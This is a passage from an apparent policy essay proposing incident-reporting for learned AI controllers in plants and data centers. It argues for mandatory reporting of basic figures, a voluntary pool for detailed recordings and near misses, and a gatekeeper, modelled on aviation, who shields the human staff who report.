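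Compulsory reporting works best for facts that are easy to define and check. A regulator could require every operator of an AI controller above a certain size to report its controller hours, trips, software versions and limits each month. These figures would reveal little about how a plant works, and they would give the pool a complete denominator for calculating event rates. Detailed recordings, operators' explanations and near misses could stay voluntary, with stronger protection. Aviation has a similar arrangement in most countries, where airlines must monitor their flights but can choose whether to share the recordings.

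A mandate would still need a regulator with authority over the plants, and so far few accidents have given legislators a reason to create one. A voluntary pool could start sooner, perhaps with a handful of data center companies that already use learned controllers. Customers and insurers could encourage membership by asking for it in contracts. If the pooled totals proved useful and cheap to collect, a later mandate would be easier to design.

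Neither approach provides a gatekeeper. Pilots' unions could insist on one because airlines needed their consent, but an AI controller has no union and no reason to withhold its data. Plant operators, maintenance contractors and software engineers do need protection, but they often work for different companies. Some plant operators have a union that could nominate a gatekeeper, while software engineers usually don't.

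The organisation that holds the data could employ the gatekeeper instead. An engineer who had disabled a failing self-test could explain why to someone outside her company, who would pass on the explanation without her name. But if only two engineers at a supplier worked on that test, their managers could easily guess which of them had talked. The gatekeeper might have to wait for similar accounts from several suppliers before reporting any of them, unless the fault was dangerous enough to report immediately.
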